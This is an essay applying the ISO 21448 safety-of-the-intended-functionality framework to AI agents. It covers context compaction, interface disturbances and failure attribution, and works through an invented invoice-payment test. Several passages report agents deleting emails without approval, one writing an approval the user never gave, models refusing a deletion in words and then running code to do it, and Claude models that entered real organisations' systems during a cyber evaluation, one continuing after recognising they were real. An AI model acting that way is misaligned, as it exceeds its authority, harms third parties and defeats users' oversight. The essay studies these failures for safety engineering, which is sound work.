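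Wang and colleagues recreated the first part of the incident with gpt-oss-120b and a simulated inbox of 460 emails. They ran the task 20 times up to the point of compaction, then continued each run in five ways, with neutral messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 continuations, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. So losing the instruction explains most of the deletions, but this model also has a performance insufficiency.

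### Mistakes that the agent takes over from itself

In one of those 13 continuations, the agent wrote text resembling an approval that the user had never given, then deleted an email. The model produces a false statement, the harness adds it to the context along with everything else, and the model acts on it at the next step. The agent in the Gemini CLI incident similarly moved files assuming it had created a folder. If the agent stores the false statement in its memory, the mistake can also reach later runs, where it looks like any other note.

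Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, examined how agents depart from their own earlier statements. They gave seven older models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code, with at most ten turns per run. One of the four tasks was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six models refused in words, but four of the six then made tool calls anyway. In the run the paper describes in detail, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and finally ran code written to remove the record. Yu and colleagues call this safety drift. They attribute it to the fact that a refusal is only text and does not end the run, so the model keeps planning.

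Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3, refused and made no tool calls. Yu and colleagues write that at least one model, which they don't name, kept its actions consistent with its words, and they take this as proof that drift is avoidable. The evidence for drift and for its avoidability is weak, because each model attempted this task only once in the mode they report, and their scoring counts any tool call as a violation, even one that only reads a file. They also didn't vary the earlier turns, so the results don't show that the content of those turns caused the later ones. By their explanation, the insufficiency is in the harness, which has no rule that a refusal ends the run.

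A request to delete a record for fun is also outside ISO 21448, because the standard's definition of misuse excludes use intended to cause harm. The study's harmless task, calculating an average profit from a file, is closer to what the standard covers. One agent found the correct figure, then repeated the same calculation until it ran out of turns, as if the result were not already in its context.

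*SafetyDrift* (2026), a separate study, uses the same name for a sequence of steps that are each safe alone but harmful together. For example, an agent may read an internal document that contains passwords and later send an email that includes them. By reading the document, the agent put the passwords into its own context and so created the condition that made the email dangerous.

### Can a system create its own triggering condition?

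Under the definitions in ISO 21448, a summary without the rule about the caterer can be a triggering condition, because a scene can include the state of the system itself. ISO's example of an action within a scenario is the car under analysis switching on its own hazard lights. ISO also mentions that vibration can make the output of a badly placed sensor noisy, so a car can disturb its own sensors. The note about conditions that build up gradually fits a context that loses one rule at each compaction.

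Czarnecki and Kuwajima's rule that a triggering condition must affect the system's input is stricter. A summary is an input to the model, but the agent as a whole produces it. Read strictly, the rule would make the chain begin earlier, with the long task that made compaction necessary, and the summary would be an output insufficiency. This makes the record tidier, and the engineer can control the task's length. But length does not explain why only some runs fail. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the inbox and the instruction were the same every time, yet 15 of the 20 summaries lost the instruction.

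Triggering conditions are harder to list in advance if they include conditions that the system creates. Engineers can measure a sensor's vibration before they sell the car, but a summary doesn't exist until a model writes it. Nobody can therefore list the possible omissions and wordings before choosing the model, and the list becomes outdated when the model changes. In Chen's test, the rate at which GLM broke the rule rose from 7% to 53% when DeepSeek wrote the summaries instead of GLM. Salle and colleagues found that changes to compaction also affect models' ordinary performance differently. Deleting a model's earlier reasoning before compaction lowered GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers from 0.59 to 0.43, but didn't lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Some scenarios that a company tested and found harmless may therefore be hazardous after it changes the model.

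A company can still list its rules in advance. It can remove each one from the context and see what the agent does, as Chen did with GLM-5.1. This shows which omissions are dangerous, but not how often they will occur. The company can also limit the ODD, because ISO allows the ODD to include the system's own condition, such as its speed or computing capability. An agent restricted to tasks that need no compaction would have handled Yue's test inbox and declined the real one.

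### A chain record for the mailbox

This record follows Yue's account and starts the chain outside the agent, with the size of the inbox. The insufficiencies remain potential because nobody has published a repeat of her session in which the instruction was preserved.

| Entry | Record for the mailbox |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Suggest which emails to archive or delete, and wait for approval |
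| Triggering condition | The inbox is too large for the context, so the harness compacts the conversation |
| Element and its insufficiency | Harness; potential insufficiency of specification: no rule to preserve a user's standing instructions. Model; potential performance insufficiency: it omits the instruction from the summary, or deletes without asking |
| Output insufficiency | A summary without the instruction to wait |
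| Hazardous behaviour | The agent deletes emails in bulk without approval |
| Condition under which harm follows | Yue needs one of the emails and cannot restore it |
| Chance for a person to intervene | Yue noticed the deletions and ordered the agent to stop, without effect; she then stopped it at the computer. Unknown: whether her messages reached the model |

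## How well do unexpected interface states fit the chain?

When the invoice agent has to use the form on the bank's website instead of its payment tool, it relies on what the screen shows, which may be a cookie notice, a redesigned form or a request to log in again. The agent's instructions mention none of these. Of the four kinds of failure, this one is closest to the accidents ISO 21448 was written for.

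### How an agent sees a screen

At each step, the harness gives the model a screenshot, a text listing of the page's structure, or both. The listing names the buttons, fields and labels, often with their positions. The model chooses an action, such as clicking at a pair of coordinates. The harness performs the action and captures the screen again. Like a car with a camera, the agent has to find an object in an image and act at the right place.

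ISO notes that a complete model of the real scene, rather than the perceived one, is possible only in simulation. An interface is software, so a tester who runs it can look up which window is open and where each button is. This makes it easier to separate sensing from planning than in an agent that only reads text. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored them separately on 1,028 single steps. GPT-4o named the right action in 90.6% of the steps but located the right element in only 3.2%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained for interfaces, located the right element in 78.3% and named the right action in 51.2%.

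The page listing can compensate for a model's weak visual perception. In the Android tests in *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80% of tasks when it could take coordinates from the listing, but 45% when it had only screenshots.

A car's camera delivers a stream of images, but the agent receives separate screen captures and can miss what happens between them. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that designers keep critical states visible on the page instead of signalling them with brief or subtle cues.

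### Where the perceived scene goes wrong

In each of these states, something that the agent takes for granted is untrue.

| Interface state | What the agent takes for granted | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up or permission dialog | The next click reaches the app | A new window is in the way and may require a decision |
| Changed layout | The controls are where they used to be | A button has moved or has a new name |
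| Slow or partial loading | The page is complete | Some of the content has not arrived |
| Unusual starting state | The app is online and ready | The network is down, or another program covers the window |
| Expired login | The session is still open | The site wants a password again |
| Live system taken for a test system | Actions affect only a simulation | They affect other people's systems |

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine common disturbances by what they change. Pop-ups and changes in screen resolution alter what the agent observes. An accidental touch of the mouse interferes with the result of an action. A lost network connection or a login check alters the environment.

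In their case studies, these disturbances misled the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It clicked on pop-ups that did not cover its target, and it mistook a window's closing for the result of its own last action. It also kept working without a network connection, or when a login needed a password it did not have. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards assuming that the environment starts out normal. In ISO's terms, that bias is a performance insufficiency, and the missing connection is the triggering condition.

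### Experiments with pop-ups, crashes and frozen screens

Chen and colleagues tested agents on 152 tasks in everyday Android apps, with and without interruptions such as battery warnings, lost connections, crashes and update prompts. The interruptions lowered the success rate from 80% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 69% to 61% for GPT-4o, and from 60% to 27% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained for phones.

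Many of the dialogs could be dismissed with a button such as "Close". When the researchers left only the harder choice, such as "Install Now", AgentCPM-GUI's completion rate on tasks it could otherwise do fell from 82% to 9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 96% to 41%. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from dismissing whatever appeared. GPT-4o and Gemini still completed every task they could otherwise do when permission dialogs appeared, but this score does not measure whether the user would have wanted to grant the permission.

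In one run, an app crashed after GPT-4o typed a search term. The model reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term, although the search bar now held a recommended keyword. Chen and colleagues conclude that the record of past actions can outweigh the current screen. The crash triggered the failure, but the screenshot showed the right information, so the weakness was in how the model used its context.

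Yang and colleagues report a steeper fall in success rate, from 21.6% to 4.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 14.4% to 2.1% for CogAgent-9B. Their evidence is weaker because the normal and abnormal conditions used different tasks, and a run counted as a success only if every click matched a recorded one. One of their examples is more useful than the averages. When a login page appeared unexpectedly on 58.com, UI-TARS chose to click the site's name, which would have sent it back to the login page in an endless loop.

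Newer models still do worse when the interface enters an unexpected state. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models and human participants on 236 tasks. Some of the disturbances they introduced were errors planted in the agent's own reasoning or clicks. The table shows success rates for four that come from the interface.

| | Undisturbed | Unexpected window | Obscured screen | Frozen screen | Jump to another app |
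|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 66.1% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 68.6% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 52.5% |

People perform almost as well with the disturbances as without them, so the disturbances do not force the error, and the insufficiency is in the agent. Gan and colleagues also trained agents in disturbed environments, and the agents largely learned to handle disturbances that last one step, but not frozen screens and loops that last several.

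### Which disturbances do the most harm

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent frameworks, one running Claude Opus 4.8 and the others GPT-5.5, on 207 web and phone tasks covering 42 types of disturbance. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Disturbances of timing, such as delays and interruptions, reduced the number of solved tasks by 35%. Misleading or contradictory content reduced it by 27%, controls that responded unexpectedly by 23%, and changes in appearance by 16%. Some types, including incoming phone calls, left no tasks solved, but each type had only about five tasks on average.

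Changes in appearance alone seem to matter little. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that cosmetic changes to the environment lowered Claude's success rate from 70.2% to 67.5% and GPT-5's from 57.6% to 56.1%, while Kimi's did not fall.

Wu and colleagues had listed unsafe actions for each task, and they also counted the runs that avoided them. Under disturbance, the share of safe runs fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude's computer-use agent and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent, a phone agent. GPT-5.5 both judged the runs and powered most of the agents, but its safety verdicts matched people's in 97% of a sample of cases.

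These tests mostly use disturbances that an agent can overcome. *ENVS* (2026), for example, interrupts desktop tasks only in ways the agent can recover from within a few actions. This is fair to the agent, but it leaves out states in which the only safe behaviour is to stop, such as a login that needs a password the agent should not have. Yang and colleagues included such cases and allowed the agent to wait or ask a human for help.

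### Changes during a single step

An agent can read every screen correctly and still fail because the screen changes before it acts. In one test from *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a login code changed from 5858 to 2860 two seconds after it appeared, while the agent was still choosing its action, and the agent entered 5858. In another test, a change elsewhere on the page moved a button, so a click aimed at where the button had been could miss. Lilienthal and Hong looked for the same gap between check and use, but between tool calls rather than within one step.

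A slower model leaves more time between looking at the screen and acting on it. If its slowness contributes to hazardous behaviour, that is a performance insufficiency. The harness can also have an insufficiency of specification if it has no rule to check the screen again just before an irreversible click.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes the most serious published case, which did not involve a strange-looking screen. Three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations while Anthropic was testing their cyber skills. The models had to find information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because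 of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had happened. In all of them, the model at first took the real systems for part of the exercise. Realistic details were no clear warning, because such exercises often contain them. The models differed once there were better signs:

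- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof of staging. It never revisited that conclusion, and its actions affected 15 real systems.
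- An internal research model noticed that a machine it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

A chain record can describe most of this. The open connection was a misconfiguration and therefore a fault, but it can also be part of a triggering condition, like the bug in the supplier register. The prompt has an insufficiency of specification because it contained a false statement and set no boundary. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Mythos 5's handling of the contrary evidence is a potential performance insufficiency. For Opus 4.7, the false belief explains why the model started each attack but not why it continued after recognising that a system was real.

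The comparison with sensing fits this case less well, because the error came from the instruction and not from a poor view of the screen. A live system and a good simulation can look the same, so a sharper screenshot would not have helped. A blocked connection would have helped, whether the model treated the system as live or simulated.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. This is the company's own account, published while an outside review by METR, which evaluates AI models, was still under discussion. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the newest model's better behaviour, because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

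### Can anyone list all the states?

ISO names weather and lighting among the elements of a scene. Engineers can describe both with a few physical quantities, such as rainfall and the height of the sun. A car that copes with light and heavy rain will probably cope with moderate rain, so a limited set of tests covers many conditions in between. There is no similar range of conditions between two web page designs, and a company can replace one with the other overnight.

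*SKILL.nb* (2026) reports that the button for opening a project's history on the code-hosting site GitLab moved between versions 16.11 and 18.9, and that the page's underlying structure changed too. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six versions each, from different eras of the internet. Agents that worked from images were vulnerable to the changes, and agents that worked from text became brittle after training on a single version. Pages can even differ between users on the same day, since the ordinary sources of variation listed in *AI Agent Systems* (2026) include trial designs, translations and layouts for different screen sizes. The paper also notes that repeated attempts can lock an account, so an agent can cause an unexpected state itself.

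The published lists of anomalies are getting longer. Yang and colleagues found seven types in 5,318 recorded sessions and acknowledged that their list lacks combinations, such as one login prompt after another. *RealGUINoise* listed 42 types a year later, and nothing indicates that this list is complete. Testers can vary the parts of a page systematically, though. *WebPageBench* (2026) offers 33 versions of eight controls and the colour theme, and 82 of its 87 test variants change exactly one control while the task stays the same. This method covers the controls that testers anticipate, but not a new kind of control or a notice with an unforeseen meaning.

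A company can list the assumptions instead of the screens. The six in the table above cover many different pages, and the harness can check some of them before each important action, such as that the session is open and the button is still where the model saw it. The company can also restrict the ODD to interface versions it has tested, which works for its own software but not for the bank's website.

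An agent can also stop more easily than a car. When a car leaves its ODD, the driver or the system must bring it to what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, which can be difficult in fast traffic. An agent facing an unfamiliar form can usually leave it unsent and call somebody. It therefore does not need to recognise every strange state, as long as it notices that the page differs from what it expected. Deadlines and expiring codes are exceptions, because waiting then causes problems too.

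### A chain record for the bank's payment form

Suppose a Polish supplier bills the company 4,000 złoty, which is worth less than €1,000. The payment tool doesn't support złoty, so the agent opens the form on the bank's website, enters the account number and amount, and selects złoty. While it checks the invoice again, the session expires. The agent logs back in, and the bank restores the account number and amount but resets the currency to euros. The agent's context still shows that it selected złoty, and the agent clicks "Pay".

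| Entry | Record for the bank's payment form |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Pay 4,000 złoty once, by the due date |
| Triggering condition | The session expires after the agent has filled in the form, and the restored form has the currency set to euros |
| Element and its insufficiency | Model; potential performance insufficiency: it relies on its earlier selection instead of the current screen. Harness; potential insufficiency of specification: no rule to compare the form with the invoice before paying |
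| Output insufficiency | The model orders a click on "Pay" while the form shows euros |
| Hazardous behaviour | The company pays €4,000 instead of 4,000 złoty |
| Condition under which harm follows | The supplier keeps the excess or goes bankrupt before returning it |
| Chance for a person to intervene | None beforehand, because the sum is below the clerk's limit; afterwards the clerk could compare the bank statement with the invoice |

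The company can repeat the run on a copy of the form, once with a session that stays open and once with a session that expires without resetting the form's currency. If the agent pays correctly both times, the trigger is the changed currency, and the login mattered only because it reset the currency. The company can then leave the reset in place and add a step that compares the form with the invoice before the agent clicks. If the payments are correct, the missing comparison was an insufficiency of specification.

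## How are an agent's triggering conditions found and confirmed?

The company that paid €4,000 instead of 4,000 złoty learned about the reset currency from that mistake. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers an earlier stage, in which engineers search a design for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, then judge whether the system responds to them acceptably.

### Searching a path planner

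Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, searched for the triggering conditions of software that plans a car's path on a German motorway. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner computes a path for the next six seconds. It rules out paths that break its constraints and picks the one with the lowest penalty from the rest. Drifting from the centre of the lane or steering hard raises the penalty. The planner solves an optimisation problem and contains no trained network, so engineers can read every rule in it.

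ISO 21448 recommends a list of methods for finding triggering conditions. Conrad and Schildbach considered ten of them relevant and used six. They examined the ODD and its scenarios, the system's architecture, its dependence on neighbouring software, the algorithm and its outputs, extreme values of quantities such as wind and tyre stiffness, and conditions that cause problems in similar systems. The methods they did not use included analysing requirements and drawing on field experience. They found difficult road situations informally, by brainstorming. Because they knew of no collection of common triggering conditions for planners, they took some from a study of lane keeping.

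The ODD analysis identified a traffic jam whose end is just beyond the six seconds that the planner looks ahead. If the car is too fast to stop within that time and cannot change lanes, it hits the last vehicle. Conrad and Schildbach propose limiting the speed to six seconds multiplied by the deceleration that the road allows. At the planner's strongest braking, 10 m/s², the limit would be 216 km/h. At the lowest friction in the original ODD, the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², so the limit would be about 32 km/h. From the ODD's top speed of 130 km/h, the car can therefore stop within six seconds on a dry road but not on an icy one, so a full description of the triggering condition has to include the road's friction as well as the jam.

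In a traffic jam, German drivers must leave a path free for ambulances. The planner could not do this because nobody had specified it, which is an insufficiency of specification. A sudden loss of grip on ice or spilled oil exposes a performance insufficiency. The requirements call for a path the car can follow, but the planner's simplified tyre model no longer fits, so it may plan a path the car cannot follow.

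The finished list has 40 numbered conditions and 14 insufficiencies. Many of the conditions are still only potential, because Conrad and Schildbach left a large simulation study to future work. Testing every combination of extreme values would take too many simulations, so they proposed testing pairs. They also know of one insufficiency without a triggering condition, in which the planner's solver fails for numerical reasons.

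### Candidates for the invoice agent

The same methods produce candidates for the invoice agent. The table gives one for each, and a longer search would find more.

| Method | Potential triggering condition | Potential insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Two invoices fall due on a day when the account covers only one | Instructions: no rule for which to pay first |
| ODD and scenarios | A supplier merges with another firm, so the name on its invoice is not in the register | Instructions: no rule for a mismatch |
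| System architecture | A supplier's bank details change after the agent has read them | Harness: no second lookup before payment |
| Functional dependencies | The register returns an empty list with a success code | Model: takes the account number from somewhere else in its context |
| Extreme values | A corrected invoice has a negative total | Payment tool: its specification does not cover negative amounts |
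| Algorithm and outputs | An invoice gives the amount as "1.250", the German way of writing 1,250 | Model: reads it as one euro and 25 cents |
| Common conditions | A tool call times out | Model: continues as if the call had worked |
| Field experience | The bank is slow, as it was when the company paid the printer twice | Payment tool: cannot recognise a repeated order |
| Foreseeable misuse | An employee submits a private bill | Model: does not check who the bill is addressed to |

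Anyone analysing an agent can draw on a longer list of common conditions than Conrad and Schildbach could, because researchers have published many tests of agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on a general assistant benchmark and on simulated customer service. Most models did almost as well as usual when the researchers injected tool faults with a probability of 20%. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning made a larger difference for many models, so different wordings of a request also belong on the list. In the customer-service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

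Conrad and Schildbach could assume that the planner's map was always accurate and that its friction value came with a maximum error. The invoice agent's account numbers come with neither a margin of error nor a date. The planner resembles a bought-in language model in that its developers did not know which car would use it. ISO allows a supplier to develop such a component on stated assumptions. The supplier documents the component's known triggering conditions and insufficiencies, and the car maker checks whether the assumptions hold in the finished car. A company that buys a payment tool or a model could ask the provider for a similar document.

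### Why a plausible cause is not enough

ISO 21448 defines an insufficiency by its effect, so it is easy to claim one after an accident. Any wrong payment could be explained by saying that some condition activated a limit of the model. A useful attribution also predicts new failures. For example, if the agent uses old account numbers when the register returns nothing, an empty result should also lead to wrong payments to other suppliers whose details have changed, and payments should be correct when the register returns the current details.

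Many published explanations of agent failures do not include predictions of this kind. Instead, a person or a language model reads finished runs and labels each one. MAST (Cemri et al., 2025), a much-cited set of labels, has 14 failure modes for systems of cooperating agents. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the MAST dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of MAST's three categories as 41.77% for specification issues, 36.94% for misalignment between agents and 21.30% for verification.

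The 41.77% is not a count of insufficiencies of specification in ISO's sense, because MAST's first category includes performance insufficiencies, such as an agent ignoring the task's instructions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to one agent system, where this mode (11.8%) and repeating completed steps (15.7%) both fell in the first category. MAST's labels also describe what an agent did, such as failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), but not the condition under which it did so. An analyst can therefore use them to fill in the output insufficiency in a chain record, but not the triggering condition.

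Some of the labelled behaviour may not cause failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that labels taken from finished runs show only correlation, and that MAST's own study found verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". The MAST study improved results by 9.4% and 15.6% by changing the design of whole systems, but this did not test the individual labels. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that better role definitions and coordination were not enough to solve the problems. A fairer comparison also needs successful runs. The method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which adjusts how agents manage their context, keeps an attribution only if the evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones.

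### A test with two conditions

The following test uses invented numbers. Suppose the company has closed the gap in the harness, so that the agent looks up a supplier's bank details when the invoice arrives and again just before payment. To find out whether the agent can still pay the wrong account, the company picks two candidate triggering conditions from the table. In the first, the bank details change after the first lookup. In the second, the second lookup returns an empty list with a success code. The company prepares four versions of one payment, one with neither condition, two with one condition each, and one with both.

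Every version uses the same invoice, model, instructions and tools. The company runs each version 200 times, in random order, on a copy of the bank, and a program checks whether the money went to the supplier's current account.

| Condition | Wrong payments in 200 runs | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Details change after the first lookup | 6 | 3% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
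| Second lookup returns an empty success | 2 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Both | 48 | 24% | 18.3% to 30.5% |

The interval gives the range of true failure rates that are compatible with the count. Someone who repeated the whole test many times would get intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. In the row without failures, only the upper end has to be calculated. It is the rate $p$ at which 200 correct payments in a row would still happen one time in twenty:

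$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 1.5\%.$$

If the two conditions simply added up, their combined rate would be

$$0\% + (3\% - 0\%) + (1\% - 0\%) = 4\%,$$

or eight wrong payments. The company counts 48. The difference of 20 percentage points has an interval of roughly 13 to 27, so chance is not a reasonable explanation, and the two conditions reinforce each other.

The failure probably occurs because the agent has only an outdated account number when the details change and the second lookup fails. If only the details change, the second lookup supplies the new number, and if only the second lookup fails, the number from the first is still correct. When both happen, the agent pays in about a quarter of the runs without mentioning that the check returned nothing. The register has an insufficiency of specification, because it may report an empty list as a success. The model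 has a performance insufficiency, because it treats a failed check as a passed one. Each causes harm mainly in combination with the other, so they form a multiple-point insufficiency.

The label does not fit perfectly, because the six wrong payments after a change of details alone suggest that the model can sometimes fail even when the register does not contribute. If that change had no effect, all six failures in the first two rows would fall into the second row only about 1.5% of the time. The evidence that the empty list alone causes failures is much weaker, because two failures would both fall into its row by chance a quarter of the time, so on its own it remains a potential triggering condition.

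A company that tested each condition separately would have found rates of 3% and 1% and missed the 24% rate. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) chose to test conditions separately in their first iteration, on a robot's emergency brake. They started from a dry road in clear weather with one stationary obstacle and added one condition at a time, such as heavy fog that the laser sensors may mistake for an object. This makes the origin of a hazard easier to identify. They also linked every condition to a cause, a consequence and a countermeasure.

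Testing pairs takes more runs but is still feasible. Ten candidate conditions form 45 pairs. Adding the ten single conditions and the undisturbed version gives 56 versions, or 11,200 runs at 200 runs each. Testing every combination of the ten would take 1,024 versions and 204,800 runs. The company can also start with fewer runs per version and add more where failures appear.

The 24% applies only to payments in which both conditions occur. Suppose bank details change between the two lookups in one payment out of 1,000, and the register wrongly returns an empty list in one out of 200. If these events are unrelated, this combination makes the agent pay the wrong account about once in 830,000 payments. But the register may return empty lists when somebody is updating it. If every change of details coincided with an empty list, the agent would pay the wrong account about once in 4,200 payments.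 To estimate the risk, the company therefore has to check its logs for how often the two conditions occur together.

### Why each version needs many runs

An agent can do different things in two runs that start identically. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. For most models, they switched off the random choice between possible next words, but the results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences and server load. They measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task as

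$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Averaged over tasks, this consistency was low for all 15 models, which ranged from early 2024 to mid-2026. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

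Average scores can hide this. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, the success rate over three complete runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 runs, found larger differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single measurements of the same system. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) explains that two measurements can have almost the same average and still disagree about many individual tasks.

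An analyst looking for a trigger has to examine individual tasks, where an agent's results can change between runs. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 32 easy planning problems three times each. It solved 18 at least once, but only 7 every time. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated the same test of a coding agent five times. Of 32 test points, 15 always passed, one always failed and 16 varied. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three. The Doubao result is a better starting point, because a failure that occurs every time is easier to link to a condition.

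Five runs would also be too few for the invented test. An agent that pays the wrong account in 3% of runs would get through five runs without an error 86% of the time, and one that does so in 24% of runs would get through 25% of the time. The company needs about 100 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 3% failure at least once, and more to measure its rate. It should also repeat the test with other suppliers, since the intervals in the table cover only differences between runs of one payment.

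### Finding the decisive step in a failed run

After an incident, a company may have one failed run and no candidate triggering condition. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for the decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action and letting the run continue would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. This definition is close to ISO's idea of a contribution, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise.

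To test whether language models can identify this step, Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the annotations, and they settled these by discussion. The labels are therefore expert judgements, not the results of repeated runs.

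Language-model judges agreed with the experts about which agent was responsible in at most 53.5% of cases, when they read the whole log at once, and about which step was responsible in at most 14.2%, when they read the log step by step. Choosing a step at random would have scored about 11.6% on average. These judgements came from GPT-4o. Two reasoning models of the time, o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not reliably better, though current models may be. The judges were more useful in aggregate. On the logs of one carefully built system, all three methods tested identified the same agent as most often responsible as the experts did. A company could use such a judge to decide which element to examine first, but not to determine what went wrong in one run.

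Newer methods make the correction and observe the result. *DoVer* (2025) turns a suspected cause into an edit, such as a changed message to an agent, and replays the run with that edit. Who&When Pro, a later dataset, introduces errors instead of correcting them. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, its 12,326 labels come from replaying runs exactly and injecting one error, so the researchers know where each failure began.

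An edit can prevent a failure without addressing its original cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis only if the proposed intervention succeeds in a replay, and acknowledges that the intervention may address something other than the earliest cause. For the invoice agent, an instruction to ask the clerk just before paying could prevent the wrong payment regardless of what went wrong earlier.

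A single replay also proves little when an agent's choices vary. In the invented test, 76% of the runs with both conditions ended in a correct payment. If the company took a failed run and repeated it from the start without changing anything, the payment would be correct about three times out of four, so almost any edit would seem to work. A replay from a later step may fail more often, because the agent keeps the history that led it astray. In both cases, the company has to compare many edited replays with many unedited ones:

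$$\text{effect of the edit} = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{unedited replay}) - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{edited replay}).$$

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this kind of comparison. It changes one step, lets the same model continue with its usual randomness, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. When two steps cause a failure together, it divides responsibility using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. In a synthetic test with a known answer, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to two interacting steps and about 0 to an irrelevant one. The total was 0.909, close to the true value of 0.91. The published validation relies on such synthetic cases, so it does not show how well the method works on real agents.

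The same calculation for the invented test treats the two conditions as the contributors. The change of details adds 3 points when it comes first and 23 when it comes second, an average of 13. The empty list adds 1 or 21, an average of 11. The two averages add up to the 24%. This split correctly suggests that both conditions matter, but unlike the four rows, it doesn't show that removing either one would prevent most of the wrong payments.

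*Beyond Skill Evolution* notes that replaying a run from the beginning is resource-intensive, and that the results are hard to interpret because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method instead edits the context at one decision point. This uses fewer resources, but it tests only what the agent does with a given history, not how that history came about.

### Matching the fix to the cause

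Clause 8 of ISO 21448 groups the countermeasures into four kinds. The table compares Conrad and Schildbach's changes to their planner with possible measures for the invoice agent. Conrad and Schildbach left misuse out of their analysis.

| Measure in Clause 8 | Path planner | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Modify the system | Add a backup planner with a more detailed model of the tyres | Let the payment tool read the account number from the register itself |
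| Restrict the function | Limit the speed, and exclude temperatures below 4 °C | Make no payments while somebody is updating the register |
| Hand over authority | Return control to the driver if input data are missing, or bring a fully automated car to a safe state | Ask the clerk whenever a lookup returns nothing |
| Address misuse | Not covered | Show the clerk the old and new account numbers side by side, so that she is less likely to approve without reading |

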